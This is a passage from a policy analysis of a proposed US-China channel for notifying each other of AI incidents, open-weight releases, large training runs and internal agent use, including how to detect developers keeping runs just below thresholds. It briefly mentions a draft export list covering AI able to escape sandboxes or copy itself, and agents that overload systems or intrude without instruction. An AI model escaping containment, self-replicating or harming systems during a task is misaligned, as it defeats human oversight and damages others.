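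A channel used so rarely can still be valuable in a crisis, but its staff would get little practice. Godek and Elmgren's proposal for routine exchanges and post-incident reviews would give them some. Without a federal reporting rule, even that one notice would have depended on OpenAI's goodwill.

**Adding open weights and capability findings.** The channel would now carry one or two notices a month between the two countries, but China would send 14 of the 18 notices. Chinese officials might reasonably ask why their developers would have to announce releases in advance when American companies, which keep most of their weights private, rarely would.

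However, Beijing is already building part of the system. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) explains that since 16 October companies have had to register exports of listed technologies in advance, even though the control list is still a draft. The list would also prohibit exports of AI that is very good at running malicious code, escaping sandboxes or copying itself, unless it is already in the public domain. To apply those definitions, officials will need much of the information in a capability notice.

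**Adding training runs** would shift the balance back towards the United States, since probably no Chinese run in the calendar reached 10²⁶ FLOP. DeepSeek-V4-Pro uses 49 billion parameters per token and was trained on 32 trillion tokens, which implies about 9.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP of pretraining, less than a tenth of the threshold. To reach the threshold, Kimi K3 would have needed about 160 trillion tokens, more than three times the largest published figure for any open-weight model in the calendar. Reinforcement learning adds an unknown amount of compute for both models.

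In principle, this allows a trade in which China announces weights and the United States announces training runs. But each government would have to disclose what it most wants to keep secret, and the American half of the trade, unlike the Chinese half, rests on guesswork.

The broad schemes start with training. Belfield would begin with notice of frontier runs, then add reports on how data centres use their chips, and later let regulators decide whether a risky model may be released. An international agency would eventually check the national systems, and only countries with a certified system could import advanced chips. That incentive might work with many countries, but China already faces American chip controls and would probably see it as another one.

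George Chen of the consultancy The Asia Group told The Straits Times (*Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*) that the United States and China may prefer to start with something relatively easy, to show results and build trust. He was comparing farm trade with AI and chip controls, but the same reasoning would favour agreeing to notify each other of incidents first and of training runs later.

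### How failure would look

Companies that want to avoid notices may keep their training runs just below the threshold, as Russia did with its exercises. Nobody would see this if the parties declared only the runs above it. Each government should therefore also report, without names, how many runs fell between 5 × 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ FLOP and how many between 10²⁶ and 2 × 10²⁶. Suppose that nine of ten runs turn out to be in the lower band. If the two bands were equally likely, the chance of a split at least that lopsided would be

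(10 + 1) ÷ 2¹⁰ ≈ 1%.

Smaller runs are normally more common, and if 60% of runs belonged in the lower band, the chance would be about 5%. One lopsided year is a reason to ask questions but does not prove evasion. If the pattern lasts two years, the threshold should automatically fall by half, which removes the benefit of staying just under the old one.

The Chinese export draft offers an early test of whether developers design models to stay under a threshold, since one of its thresholds is two trillion parameters. Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8 are both above it, and Colville reports that Alibaba has promised models of five to ten trillion. A series of new Chinese models with 1.9 trillion parameters would suggest that developers were avoiding the rule.

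A channel with no notifications is harder to interpret. In September 2026 the press covered the Medicare and German cases heavily, but a channel between the United States and China would rightly have carried neither. November is less clear. In the week of 19 November, Zvi noted another rise in cyber incidents. Most came with assurances that no attack had taken place and that, for example, AI had overloaded a system or a rushed security patch had crashed it.

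A government that hears nothing in such a month cannot tell whether the other side found nothing notifiable or did not look. Each side should therefore send a short message every month, even when it has nothing to report. The message should name the public incidents the sender considered and explain why it left each one out. Beijing could add anonymous totals from the reports that Chinese companies already have to file. Public sources are a poor substitute for these messages because they can disappear. Z.ai, for example, has removed its ledger of software flaws from its website and now plans to publish findings through state databases.

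A flood of trivial notices would probably begin with internal use. Mediasat reports that one Anthropic engineer used Fable 5.2 to build a prototype operating system, with more than 1,000 agents working around the clock for eight days. That is at least 24,000 agent-hours a day, so a single engineer would pass the draft's weekly threshold in about five hours. Every new frontier model would then need a notice, and passing the threshold would not show how heavily the company relied on the model. A better threshold would be a tenth of the highest weekly use that any developer declared in the previous quarter. Limited releases should move to a quarterly list, since all seven limited-release notices in the test repeated public news. That change alone would cut the total from 34 notices to 27.

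Disputes over wording have already started. The White House said that the two leaders had agreed to write "super intelligence", according to The Straits Times, but the Chinese statement kept "AI". An agreement could avoid both terms if it defined the systems it covers by what they can do. ChinaTalk finds a similar problem in the export rules, which do not clearly define what counts as exporting a model. The draft list avoids that question by tying publication to the first download.

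The investor Stephen Wu asked, in written comments to AFP published by The Straits Times, whether an "incident" would include a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash. The draft list clearly covers the stolen model. It covers the intrusion if nobody instructed the model to break in, or if the harm is severe. It is unclear whether the list covers a crash caused by trading agents, because prices can collapse while exchanges and banks keep working. It is equally unclear whether it covers an agent that overloads a public website, since the agent has not entered any system and may not have caused any damage.

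Negotiators will not foresee every such case, so the agreement should include an annex of worked examples and a rule that a dispute does not extend the deadline for notice. A government that doubts whether an event qualifies would send the notice on time and mark it as disputed. The two sides would settle the point at their next regular meeting and add the result to the annex.
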